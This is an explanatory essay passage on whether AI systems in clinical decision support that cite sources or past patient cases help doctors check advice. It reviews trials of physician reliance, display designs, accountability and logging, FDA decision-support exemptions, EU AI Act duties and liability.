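Links to the exact source passage can make checking quicker. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested Scout, an assistant at Duke Health that answers questions about the current patient and links each claim to that patient's chart. Twenty clinicians and other staff completed ten tasks each, half with Scout and half with the record system alone. Tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it, even though participants were told to verify their work. Senior physicians who didn't know which tool produced each result rated the Scout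 results about equally accurate and somewhat more complete.

Participants still thought they had performed slightly worse with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that finding information by hand makes people more familiar with it and so more confident. The trial had no version of Scout without citations, and its main text doesn't report how often people opened them, so it can't show the effect of the citations. The results do make it plausible that a doctor could check a well-linked record and still save some time.

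### What doctors did after reading the citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of requiring doctors to look at the evidence. They built CORA, a system that answers questions about skin disease and cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total.

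For each question, a physician first chose an answer alone. The physician then saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, with relevant sentences highlighted, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and kept or changed the original choice. The researchers didn't tell the physicians that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

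An average can hide how well people distinguish good advice from bad, so Chanda and colleagues also used two measures from earlier research on appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance covers decisions where the physician started out wrong and the system was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the system's answer:

110 / 171 = 64.3%

Relative self-reliance covers decisions where the physician started out right and the system was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer:

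31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, both would be 100 percent. Someone who always copied the system would score 100 on the first and zero on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. The physicians were somewhere in between, but their behavior depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported CORA's answer:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
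| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions (65 percent). They switched to right answers that seemed supported 77 percent of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. Once they accepted that a passage supported an answer, they showed little further ability to tell whether the answer was right.

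The physicians' judgment of the passages did not reliably filter out wrong answers either. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that physicians saw support for CORA's answer in 46 of the 92 decisions (50 percent) where it was wrong, compared with about 81 percent of those where it was right. They explain that a passage can concern the right disease and the right drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. Case 1147 could mislead a doctor in the same way, because it concerns the right disease and drug but not the heart.

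In another 44 decisions, the physician and CORA both started out wrong, and all 44 final answers were wrong too. Some of the passages may have contained the right answer, but reading them didn't lead any physician to it. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes citations will help doctors find mistakes they share with the system.

In six of the 23 cases where physicians abandoned a right answer, CORA had chosen that answer too, so wrong advice doesn't account for those changes. Chanda and colleagues don't explain these six reversals, some of which might have come from misread passages or simple slips.

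### Was it unreasonable to defer?

The physicians in the study couldn't know which of CORA's answers were wrong. In 144 decisions, a citation seemed supportive and either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. CORA was right in 121 of them (84 percent). If the physicians had always sided with CORA in these decisions, they would have finished with 121 right answers instead of 101.

If physicians had copied all of CORA's answers, they would have been right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, more than the 82.6 percent they achieved by using their judgment. Their low resistance to wrong advice therefore doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, since anyone who follows a usually reliable signal will also follow it when it is wrong.

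Hospitals ask doctors to review advice so that they catch the cases where it is wrong, and a doctor who overrules about a third of the wrong answers that come with a plausible source misses most of them. The balance of benefit and harm also depends on how serious each mistake is. An exam counts every mistake equally, but a missed heart risk could do more harm than several slightly inferior choices of regimen.

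### How much of this the citations caused

In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians saw CORA's answer and then judged for themselves whether it seemed supported, so support wasn't randomly assigned. Physicians who were unsure of their original choice may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to switch than confident physicians, who may have read the same passage more critically. Confidence could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table even if the citations changed no one's mind.

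The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the physicians might have improved just as much from the answers alone, or even from a second look at the question. Doctors can follow bad advice even when it comes without sources. Chanda and colleagues mention a trial in which a language model's flawed suggestions, shown without evidence, made doctors less accurate despite their training in AI literacy.

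The results on wrong advice come from small groups. The 95 percent confidence interval for resistance is 17 to 53 percent when a citation seemed supportive and 79 to 100 percent when none did. These intervals don't overlap, so the association is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Some features of the study probably made the physicians more careful than they would be at work. They had to rate every passage before continuing, the software highlighted what to read, and the researchers left out questions for which CORA cited more than five passages. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, so the physicians couldn't trust a passage just because its source was famous. In a hospital, physicians might trust Case 1147 because it was "treated here by our own tumor board."

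The study also used fewer than half of the original questions, only those for which CORA classified its search results as sufficient. When a search finds little, the passages may look weaker and make doctors more cautious, or they may be just relevant enough to mislead them.

### Past cases as sources

The physicians in the study read passages from clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook, and none of them evaluated a cited patient's case. Doctors might be more skeptical of a hospital case than of a guideline, because they know that one patient proves little. But they might also accept a case more readily, because almost any record of a patient who received carfilzomib seems to support giving carfilzomib.

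Chanda and colleagues did test the system itself with past cases. For a second set of questions, they took case reports published in 2025 or later, removed the diagnoses, and let CORA search 7,936 older case reports. They ran both sets with five language models and measured how many percentage points retrieval added to each model's accuracy:

| Model | Exam questions, searching guidelines and a textbook | New case reports, searching older ones |
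| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 22.7 |

Older cases helped with new ones, which is encouraging for a case memory. But the cases were published reports, and the task was to name a diagnosis, which has a known answer more often than a choice between treatments does. The two sets also used different questions, so the larger gains in the right-hand column don't show that cases are better sources than guidelines.

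The strongest model gained the least from retrieval. GPT-5's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 92.7 to 93.0 percent, while Gemma 3's rose from 76.9 to 85.5 percent. Newer models may therefore gain little accuracy from retrieval on such questions, but clinicians would still see the citations and could be persuaded by them.

The physicians saw answers from Llama 4, for which retrieval added only 1.4 points on the exam questions, so most of the advice's accuracy did not depend on search. The study had no group without citations, so it can't show whether physicians would have accepted as much of the correct advice without seeing sources.

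### Residents working with HemaGuide

Zoller and colleagues tested doctors with HemaGuide, a system that retrieves hospital patients' cases. Four residents, doctors still training in their specialty, recommended treatments for 30 complex blood-cancer cases with and without the system. Without it, their recommendations matched the tumor board's in about 60 percent of cases. With it, they performed nearly as well as senior physicians working in their own subspecialty, and better in some comparisons.

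This is good evidence that the whole system can bring a less experienced doctor's decisions closer to the board's. It can't isolate the effect of the cited cases, because HemaGuide also supplied a finished recommendation, guideline flowcharts and research papers, and no group received the recommendation without the past cases. HemaGuide may also have handled some of the 30 cases in guideline mode, which doesn't use past cases.

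The residents could have improved by copying HemaGuide's recommendations without examining any evidence. In a separate test on complex cases, its recommendations were correct in a median of 11.5 to 12.75 of 15 cases, depending on the disease, or roughly 80 percent. A resident who normally matched the board 60 percent of the time could have approached 80 percent by copying them. Zoller and colleagues would have to report how often residents rejected HemaGuide's wrong recommendations, as Chanda and colleagues did for CORA, to show whether the residents were also checking.

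The article's text also doesn't specify the order in which the residents worked with and without support, or whether that order was randomized. If they saw the same cases twice, some of the improvement could have come from thinking about them again. With only ten cases per disease group, one more match raises a resident's score for that group by ten percentage points.

### Trust in irrelevant sources

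Ding and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of citations by varying them at random. Some participants received web links that a search engine had found for the chatbot's answer, and others received links retrieved for other people's questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Participants trusted answers with citations more overall, and they trusted answers with random citations less than those with relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the direct comparison in the article's main text covers only random citations that participants had checked, and most participants didn't check. Trust in those answers averaged 7.55, statistically indistinguishable from 7.73 for answers without citations.

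A randomly chosen patient from a hospital's myeloma records would be harder to recognize as irrelevant than a web address on an unrelated subject. A doctor could look at the case briefly and still think it fitted.

Participants who checked a source tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have made them skeptical, or skeptical people may check more. The study measured trust, not whether participants believed false answers, and its participants weren't choosing treatments.

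*Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care* summarizes a randomized study by Carl and colleagues of UroBot, which cites sources for its advice on urological cancers. Physicians trusted UroBot more than ChatGPT, and it scored 84 percent for verifiability, compared with 35 percent for ChatGPT. But UroBot's recommendations were also correct more often (73 percent versus 50 percent), so here too it is unclear whether physicians trusted it for its citations, its better advice, or both.

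### The pull of a single patient

A doctor could find one past patient more persuasive than a table of results. The cited patient has an age, a history and perhaps a recovery, so the doctor can easily picture the current patient following the same course. A count such as "four of 12 patients responded" is harder to picture. Psychologists call the tendency to let particulars outweigh such counts base-rate neglect.

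One patient's success should change the estimated response rate only slightly. In the earlier example, 4 of 12 similar patients (33 percent) responded to regimen A. If another hospital reported one more similar patient who responded, the rate would rise to 38 percent (5 of 13). If Case 1147 is already among the original 12, learning its details shouldn't change the estimate, and a doctor who becomes much more optimistic about regimen A after reading about this patient's recovery has counted the same patient twice.

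Ding and colleagues found that five citations earned no more trust than one, which suggests that trust may not depend on the amount of evidence. However, most participants never looked at what the sources were, and average trust was already high without citations, which left limited room for it to rise. The result makes it plausible that one cited patient could reassure a doctor as much as five, but it doesn't measure the effect of a patient's story.

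A hospital could measure that effect directly by giving two groups of doctors the same response rates for both regimens, showing Case 1147 to only one group, and asking everyone to estimate the current patient's chance of responding. Any difference between the groups' average estimates beyond chance would be due to the case's influence on the doctors, since the case adds nothing to the counts.

### Displays that might help

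One approach is to make the original text easier to reach. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe a summary in which a reader can click any sentence to open the patient's note at the matching line. Forty-six clinicians and medical students tried it on invented charts and gave it an average usability score of 86 out of 100. One participant liked being able to "verify the statements that matter" without losing their place.

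The study had no comparison group and didn't measure whether anyone caught an error. Two of the three researchers work for the company Abstractive Health. The software finds the matching line by comparing embeddings, and classifies a summary sentence as verified if the similarity is at least 0.7. Embeddings can miss a negation, so a sentence that reverses the meaning of the note might still be classified as verified. A doctor who clicked on the sentence would see the contradiction, but might be less likely to click if the interface displayed it as verified.

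Clicking on a summary's sentences also can't reveal what the summary leaves out. *CARE* (2026) describes a display that flags content missing from a medical summary. In a small randomized test, the share of omitted content that either the clinician or the display identified rose from 50 to 79 percent.

That measure counts a flag in the display's favor even if the clinician ignores it. The clinicians' own detection rose by only about 10 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. All three clinicians were co-authors. They independently highlighted about half of the omissions the display flagged. The other half could be important details they missed or flags that weren't worth their time.

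When advice cites a past case, the most useful omissions to flag would often be differences between that patient and the current one. A list of these differences, or a counterexample from the case memory, would draw the doctor's attention to the current patient's heart failure. A counterexample could also balance the influence of Case 1147 with that of another patient's case.

In the CORA results, physicians resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no support for it, so a display that exposed weak precedents could help them. But they also rejected correct advice in 33 of 50 decisions when it seemed unsupported. Any two patients differ in many ways, and a long list of differences could make a good precedent look bad.

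A rough calculation shows how selective the display would need to be. It assumes, generously, that the physicians' view of the citations caused the differences in the table. If a list of differences made every seemingly supportive citation look unsupportive, physicians would keep about 13 more right answers when the advice was wrong but miss about 52 corrections when it was right. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the list would have to cast doubt on wrong advice about four times as often as on right advice to break even. A list limited to differences that bear on the recommended drug would be more likely to do this than a complete list.

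Automatic warnings have the same problem. Gao and colleagues had a language model look for unsupported claims in Scout's answers and then checked 187 claims by hand. The model had flagged 17, but the patients' charts supported 11 of those. Clinicians who repeatedly investigate false alarms may start to ignore correct warnings too.

Extra evidence can also make people defer to advice more without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Chanda and colleagues cite a radiology study that used heatmaps, which highlight parts of an image to explain an AI's diagnosis. The heatmaps led radiologists to defer faster to both correct and incorrect diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues propose tests of systems that warn when the search was weak, that distinguish a source that proves the answer from one that only matches its subject, and that require a check before the doctor changes an answer.

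Such tests should vary the advice and the citations separately. Doctors would receive right and wrong recommendations, each with no citation, a cited case, or a cited case with a list of its differences from the current patient's. They would record their own choice before seeing the advice, as in the CORA study, so that researchers could count both the errors the doctors corrected and the right answers they abandoned.

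The tests would need to be much larger than the existing ones. To detect an increase from 65 to 80 percent in how often doctors resist wrong advice, each version would need about 140 decisions in which the doctor starts out right and the advice is wrong. Only 48 of CORA's 736 decisions were of this kind. At that rate, each version would need more than 2,100 decisions, or about 130 doctors answering 16 questions each. Including more wrong recommendations would reduce these numbers, but doctors who noticed would become more suspicious than they would be of a system that is usually right.

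## Whether a traceable citation makes anyone answerable

Suppose the doctor accepts the recommendation and prescribes carfilzomib. After the second dose, the patient's heart failure gets much worse, and they spend two weeks in intensive care. The patient wants to know why anyone thought the drug was suitable. The chart contains the recommendation and its stated reason, Case 1147. According to premise 7, this citation helps the patient get an answer from a particular person or institution.

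### What accountability needs besides a citation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum to which the actor must answer, such as a court, a professional association, a manager or a journalist. For the myeloma patient, the forum might be the hospital's complaints office or the body that licenses doctors.

Bovens divides this definition into seven elements, and the citation contributes to only some of them:

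| Element | What the citation of Case 1147 contributes |
| --- | --- |
| A relationship between an actor and a forum | Nothing |
| An obligation on the actor | Nothing |
| Explanation and justification | One stated reason, possibly incomplete |
| The actor's conduct | Part of what the system did, but not what the doctor did |
| Questions from the forum | Something specific to ask about |
| Judgment | A fact to judge, but no standard to judge it by |
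| Possible consequences | Nothing |

Bovens argues that transparency alone isn't accountability, because it doesn't necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A hospital could open every cited case to every doctor without anyone asking about Case 1147. Traceability has the same limit, because an engineer could follow the citation to the original document, find a fault and fix it without telling the patient. A letter explaining the recommendation to the patient would go further, but if the patient couldn't dispute it and nobody could face consequences, the hospital would only be providing information.

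Being answerable is also different from being legally liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people often confuse responsibility with liability, especially the duty to pay compensation. An insurer could pay the patient without anyone explaining the decision. A doctor could explain it fully to a panel of colleagues and lose the right to prescribe carfilzomib unsupervised, without owing anyone money.

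Norman Daniels and James Sabin proposed a related test for insurers and health services that decide which treatments to fund. It has four conditions: the reasons for each decision are public, fair-minded people would accept them as relevant, patients can appeal and bring new evidence, and someone enforces the other three. Choosing a drug for one patient is a different kind of decision, but a system that advises on every relapsed myeloma patient at a hospital can have much the same effect as a funding policy.

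Case 1147 is a confidential record, so it can't meet the publicity condition. The hospital could instead publish its rules for selecting cases, including how old a case may be and whether heart disease affects the match. Under the relevance condition, few people would accept "a similar patient received it" as a reason once they learned that nobody had compared the two patients' hearts. The patient would also need to appeal before the first dose, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes after someone has acted.

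### Who has to answer for the harm

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and she identified four barriers to it. So many people contribute to a system that no one seems responsible for what it does. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

Even if the "many hands" problem arises here, an investigator can put different questions to each party, because each did something different. The doctor followed the system, the developer relied on the hospital's records, the hospital left the final decision to the doctor, and the board that decided Case 1147 had never heard of the current patient.

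The treating doctor has to answer for giving carfilzomib to someone with heart failure, because the danger is well known and the diagnosis was in the patient's chart. The doctor should be able to say whether they ordered a heart scan, considered another drug and told the patient about the risk. But they can't fairly be expected to answer for an error in an old record that the hospital wouldn't let them open.

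The hospital decided which cases to store and whether to use the system. It has to explain why Case 1147 contained nothing about the heart, whether anyone had compared the stored text with the original notes, and how much time doctors had to check citations.

The developer chose to rank past patients by their earlier treatments and to display a reason for the drug without pointing out what that reason omitted. If the language model came from another company, that company is also involved, because the model may have tended to recommend carfilzomib before it was given any case.

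The board owes the patient in Case 1147 an explanation of its decision. It didn't recommend carfilzomib for anyone else, and its members may not have known that their notes would be used as advice. An investigator could still ask them why they chose the drug. Blaming them for the later harm would be unfair and would probably lead future boards to write down less.

How the responsibility divides depends on what went wrong:

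| What the investigator finds | Who has the most to explain |
| --- | --- |
| The record said "heart function normal", but the summary omitted it | Developer |
| Nobody had put heart function into the case memory | Hospital |
| The screen warned that heart function was missing, but the doctor ordered no scan | Doctor |
| The system recommends carfilzomib just as often without Case 1147 | Developer and model supplier |

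The citation could read exactly the same in all four situations. To tell them apart, the investigator needs other records.

### What an investigator would need

| Record | Question it could settle |
| --- | --- |
| Model version and settings | Can anyone repeat the run? |
| The query and patient data the system received | Did they include the heart failure? |
| Version of the case memory | What did Case 1147 contain that day? |
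| Every retrieved case, with its score | Had similar patients received other drugs? |
| Cases the system rejected, and why | Did it drop a patient with heart failure? |
| Exact text given to the final model | Did the summary mention the heart? |
| What the screen displayed | Could the doctor have seen a warning? |
| What the doctor opened, and when | Did anyone check Case 1147 before prescribing? |
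| The doctor's decision and reasons | Did the doctor weigh the danger to the heart? |

The citation gives one case number, but HemaGuide's log would show much more, including the retrieved cases and their scores. Suppose its first search returned six patients, the model kept three, and one of the three it dropped had heart failure and received pomalidomide. An investigator with the full list could find this counterexample in minutes, but wouldn't know it existed from the citation alone.

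Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose a system designed around such records. A tamper-evident log would store the inputs, the retrieved evidence and the steps of the system's reasoning. It would also record every change to the knowledge base, so an auditor could reconstruct what information the system had on a given day.

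Alu and Oluwadare haven't built the design, which draws on guidelines and papers instead of past patients. They expect a known source to support every assertion "by construction", but the tests of quotations from guidelines make this doubtful. Similarly, if a language model writes the steps in the reasoning log, the log may accurately record a post-rationalization.

In *Healthcare Agent Orchestrator (HAO) for Patient Summarization in Molecular Tumor Boards*, Microsoft researchers Blondeel, Preston and colleagues (2025) describe a comparable system they built for tumor boards. Its AI agents prepare material about the current patient, with inline citations and an auditable trail of intermediate results. Doctors question the agents in the same Microsoft Teams thread they use to coordinate the case, which could also help establish who asked for what. The researchers tested how completely one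 agent summarized 71 patients' records, but not whether an investigator could use the trail to find the cause of a mistake.

Most logs record more about the software than about the people using it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes recording when authority passed between a person and the system, when someone exercised oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a software team that spent about 32 person-hours setting up a log of its language model's activity. The log identified only the customer organization, not the individual user. In a hospital, a log like this could show that the hematology department had received the carfilzomib advice but not which doctor had approved it.

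Recording everything would create other problems. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that detailed logs can expose workers' actions and private records to people who don't need them. It recommends limiting who can use a log and for what purpose, and providing a way to extract only the evidence a dispute requires. A log of every case a doctor opened would also reveal the doctor's working habits. If managers used it to rate performance, doctors might start clicking every citation without reading any.

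### Whether citations expose mistakes or shift the blame

A citation gives a reviewer something specific to contest. If the system had recommended carfilzomib without giving a reason, the hospital could have replied that the software had taken everything into account and ranked the drug best. Once the system cites Case 1147, the patient's representative can ask whether the patient in that case had heart failure. That question has a factual answer, and the hospital would be embarrassed to answer "no" or "we never recorded it."

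The definite question that a citation raises may be the wrong one. If Case 1147 had no influence on the advice, the inquiry could spend weeks on an old record while the real fault lay in the model. This is a serious problem for preventing further harm, but less of one for holding someone answerable, because a hospital that displayed Case 1147 as the reason for the advice can't easily excuse itself by saying that it wasn't. The hospital should also answer for giving doctors a false reason.

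Critics also worry that citations shift blame to the doctor. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". An article on AIhub explains that this person takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the energy of an impact. A developer could say that Case 1147 was one click away and the doctor chose not to read it. But if a doctor sees 12 patients in a morning and the advice for each cites three cases, spending five minutes on every case would take three hours.

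Defenders of citations can reply that doctors were already responsible for their prescriptions. Records of how doctors use the citations could even help the doctor. If the log showed that none of the hospital's 40 doctors had ever spent more than a minute on a cited case, the hospital would have trouble treating this doctor's haste as a personal failing. The doctor can use this defense only if the hospital keeps such records and the doctor can obtain them.

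The AIhub article adds that people in the crumple zone correct the system's errors every day, and that the system gets the credit for being reliable. If five doctors had rejected carfilzomib for patients with heart failure and nobody had counted the rejections, the system would have looked safe until a sixth doctor accepted the advice. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) suggests monitoring how often clinicians override such systems. A hospital that did this could have noticed the pattern before anyone was harmed.

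Citing past cases can also make old habits look authoritative. "Our own tumor board chose this" sounds like a considered judgment, even if the board chose carfilzomib mainly because it always had. But citations can also help reviewers detect such habits. If 60 of the last 70 carfilzomib recommendations cited decisions from before a better drug became available, anyone who checked the dates would see the problem. A habit the model learned in training would be much harder to find. The objection is therefore strongest where doctors see one precedent at a time and nobody examines the citations as a group.

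### The American exemption for advice that doctors can check

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check the advice helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support isn't a medical device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals or patterns such as gene sequences.
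2. It uses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance reissued on January 29, sets out the agency's current interpretation. A case memory fits criterion 2 awkwardly because the FDA's examples of "other medical information" include guidelines, studies, textbooks and drug labels, but not other patients' records. The FDA also expects such information to be independently verified and to omit nothing material. Case 1147 would probably not meet that standard, since it contains nothing about the heart.

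Criterion 3 allows software to list or rank treatment options, but not to give a specific treatment directive. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The myeloma patient has more than one reasonable option, so a system that recommended only carfilzomib would probably remain a device. A system that ranked carfilzomib above pomalidomide could qualify for the exemption if it met the other criteria.

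For criterion 4, the FDA recommends identifying the sources and making them available to the user, so citing a case number would be hard to defend if the doctor can't open the record. The agency also wants the output to show relevant unknowns, such as missing data. A line reading "Earlier patient's heart function not recorded" would be in the spirit of this advice.

Software for urgent decisions fails criterion 4 because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 FDA presentation, Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency no longer considers time pressure under criterion 3 but still does under criterion 4. An emergency triage assistant like the one from Hong Kong would therefore probably count as a device.

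This rule gives developers a good reason to show their sources, but it also means that citations can help exempt a product from FDA oversight, leaving the doctor as the main safeguard. The exemption depends on whether the software is meant to let doctors review its advice, not on how often or how well they do so. The FDA acknowledges that people over-rely on automated suggestions and says some developers may need to test usability. Physicians in the CORA study accepted some wrong answers even though they had access to the sources.

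### Logging, oversight and explanation in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Most clinical decision support will fall into this group, because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But an amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed these duties for medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. Cooley adds that product models already lawfully on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting these duties, unless their design changes significantly.

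From that date, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, with a level of traceability appropriate to their purpose. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that the Act never defines traceability. A European technical standard on logging may supply more detail, but it was still a draft open for public comment in August 2026.

The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Their logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. An investigator would want almost the same information about a search for similar patients, but Article 12 doesn't require clinical systems to record it.

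The developer may also delete the logs too soon. The minimum retention period is six months, according to *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for checking compliance with the Act. If the system recommended carfilzomib in March and the patient complained in October, the developer might already have deleted the log, even with the citation still in the chart, unless another law required longer storage. Article 21 lets regulators request logs from the developer but gives the patient no such right.

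*Agentic process evidence* (2026) emphasizes that keeping a log doesn't satisfy the Act's separate duty of human oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, and the hospital must assign this task to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This partly addresses the crumple zone problem, because a hospital that gave the doctor no time to check could have to defend that arrangement.

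*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal requirements of the logging rule without showing that effective oversight was possible. For example, a log might contain entries showing that the carfilzomib recommendation appeared at 9:14 and that a doctor approved it at 9:15. Those entries would prove that someone clicked a button, but not that they could have learned about the earlier patient's heart.

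The Act also creates a right to an explanation, but the myeloma patient probably couldn't use it. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's current text, lets people ask what role an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and what the main elements of that decision were. But the right covers only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes emergency triage systems but not a treatment recommender that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. Once the rules for Annex III take effect on December 2, 2027, a patient might therefore be able to demand an explanation for a long wait in the emergency department but not for a recommendation of a dangerous cancer drug.

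Even the duties planned for 2028 could shrink. During the 2026 negotiations, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued against a proposal that would have kept the "high-risk" label on medical devices but removed any meaningful obligations attached to it. Lawmakers dropped that proposal, but Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a pending revision of medical device law that would make much the same change. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also lets the European Commission limit individual AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection.

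### Compensation and appeal

A patient who sues a doctor for negligence typically has to show that the care fell below an accepted professional standard and that this caused the harm. Case 1147 could help either side. The doctor could argue that a board of specialists had made the same choice for a similar patient. The patient's lawyer could reply that the earlier patient had a healthy heart and that the doctor would have learned this by opening the record. The patient would still need medical evidence that another drug would probably have avoided the harm.

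The patient may also have a claim against the developer. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If the patient can show that a claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. This could give patients access to logs that the AI Act makes available only to regulators, if the logs still exist.

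*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) suggests that a tribunal might reject the argument that the user should have checked the source. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after traveling, but its answer linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another.

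A hospital or developer would have a stronger argument against a doctor, who is trained and has a duty to use their own judgment. But the patient in intensive care is in much the same position as the airline's customer. The patient had no reason to doubt the advice, had no way to check it because Case 1147 is confidential, and may not even have known that software was involved.

The hospital need not wait for a change in the law to let patients contest such advice before treatment. The doctor would tell the patient that software had recommended carfilzomib and cited an earlier patient whose heart health was unknown. The patient could then ask for a review by a hematologist and a cardiologist not involved in the decision. The reviewers would open the full record, reply in writing within two days, and have the authority to change the treatment. If they found that the earlier patient had a healthy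 heart, they would add this to the case memory, so that the next doctor who was cited Case 1147 would also see the difference.
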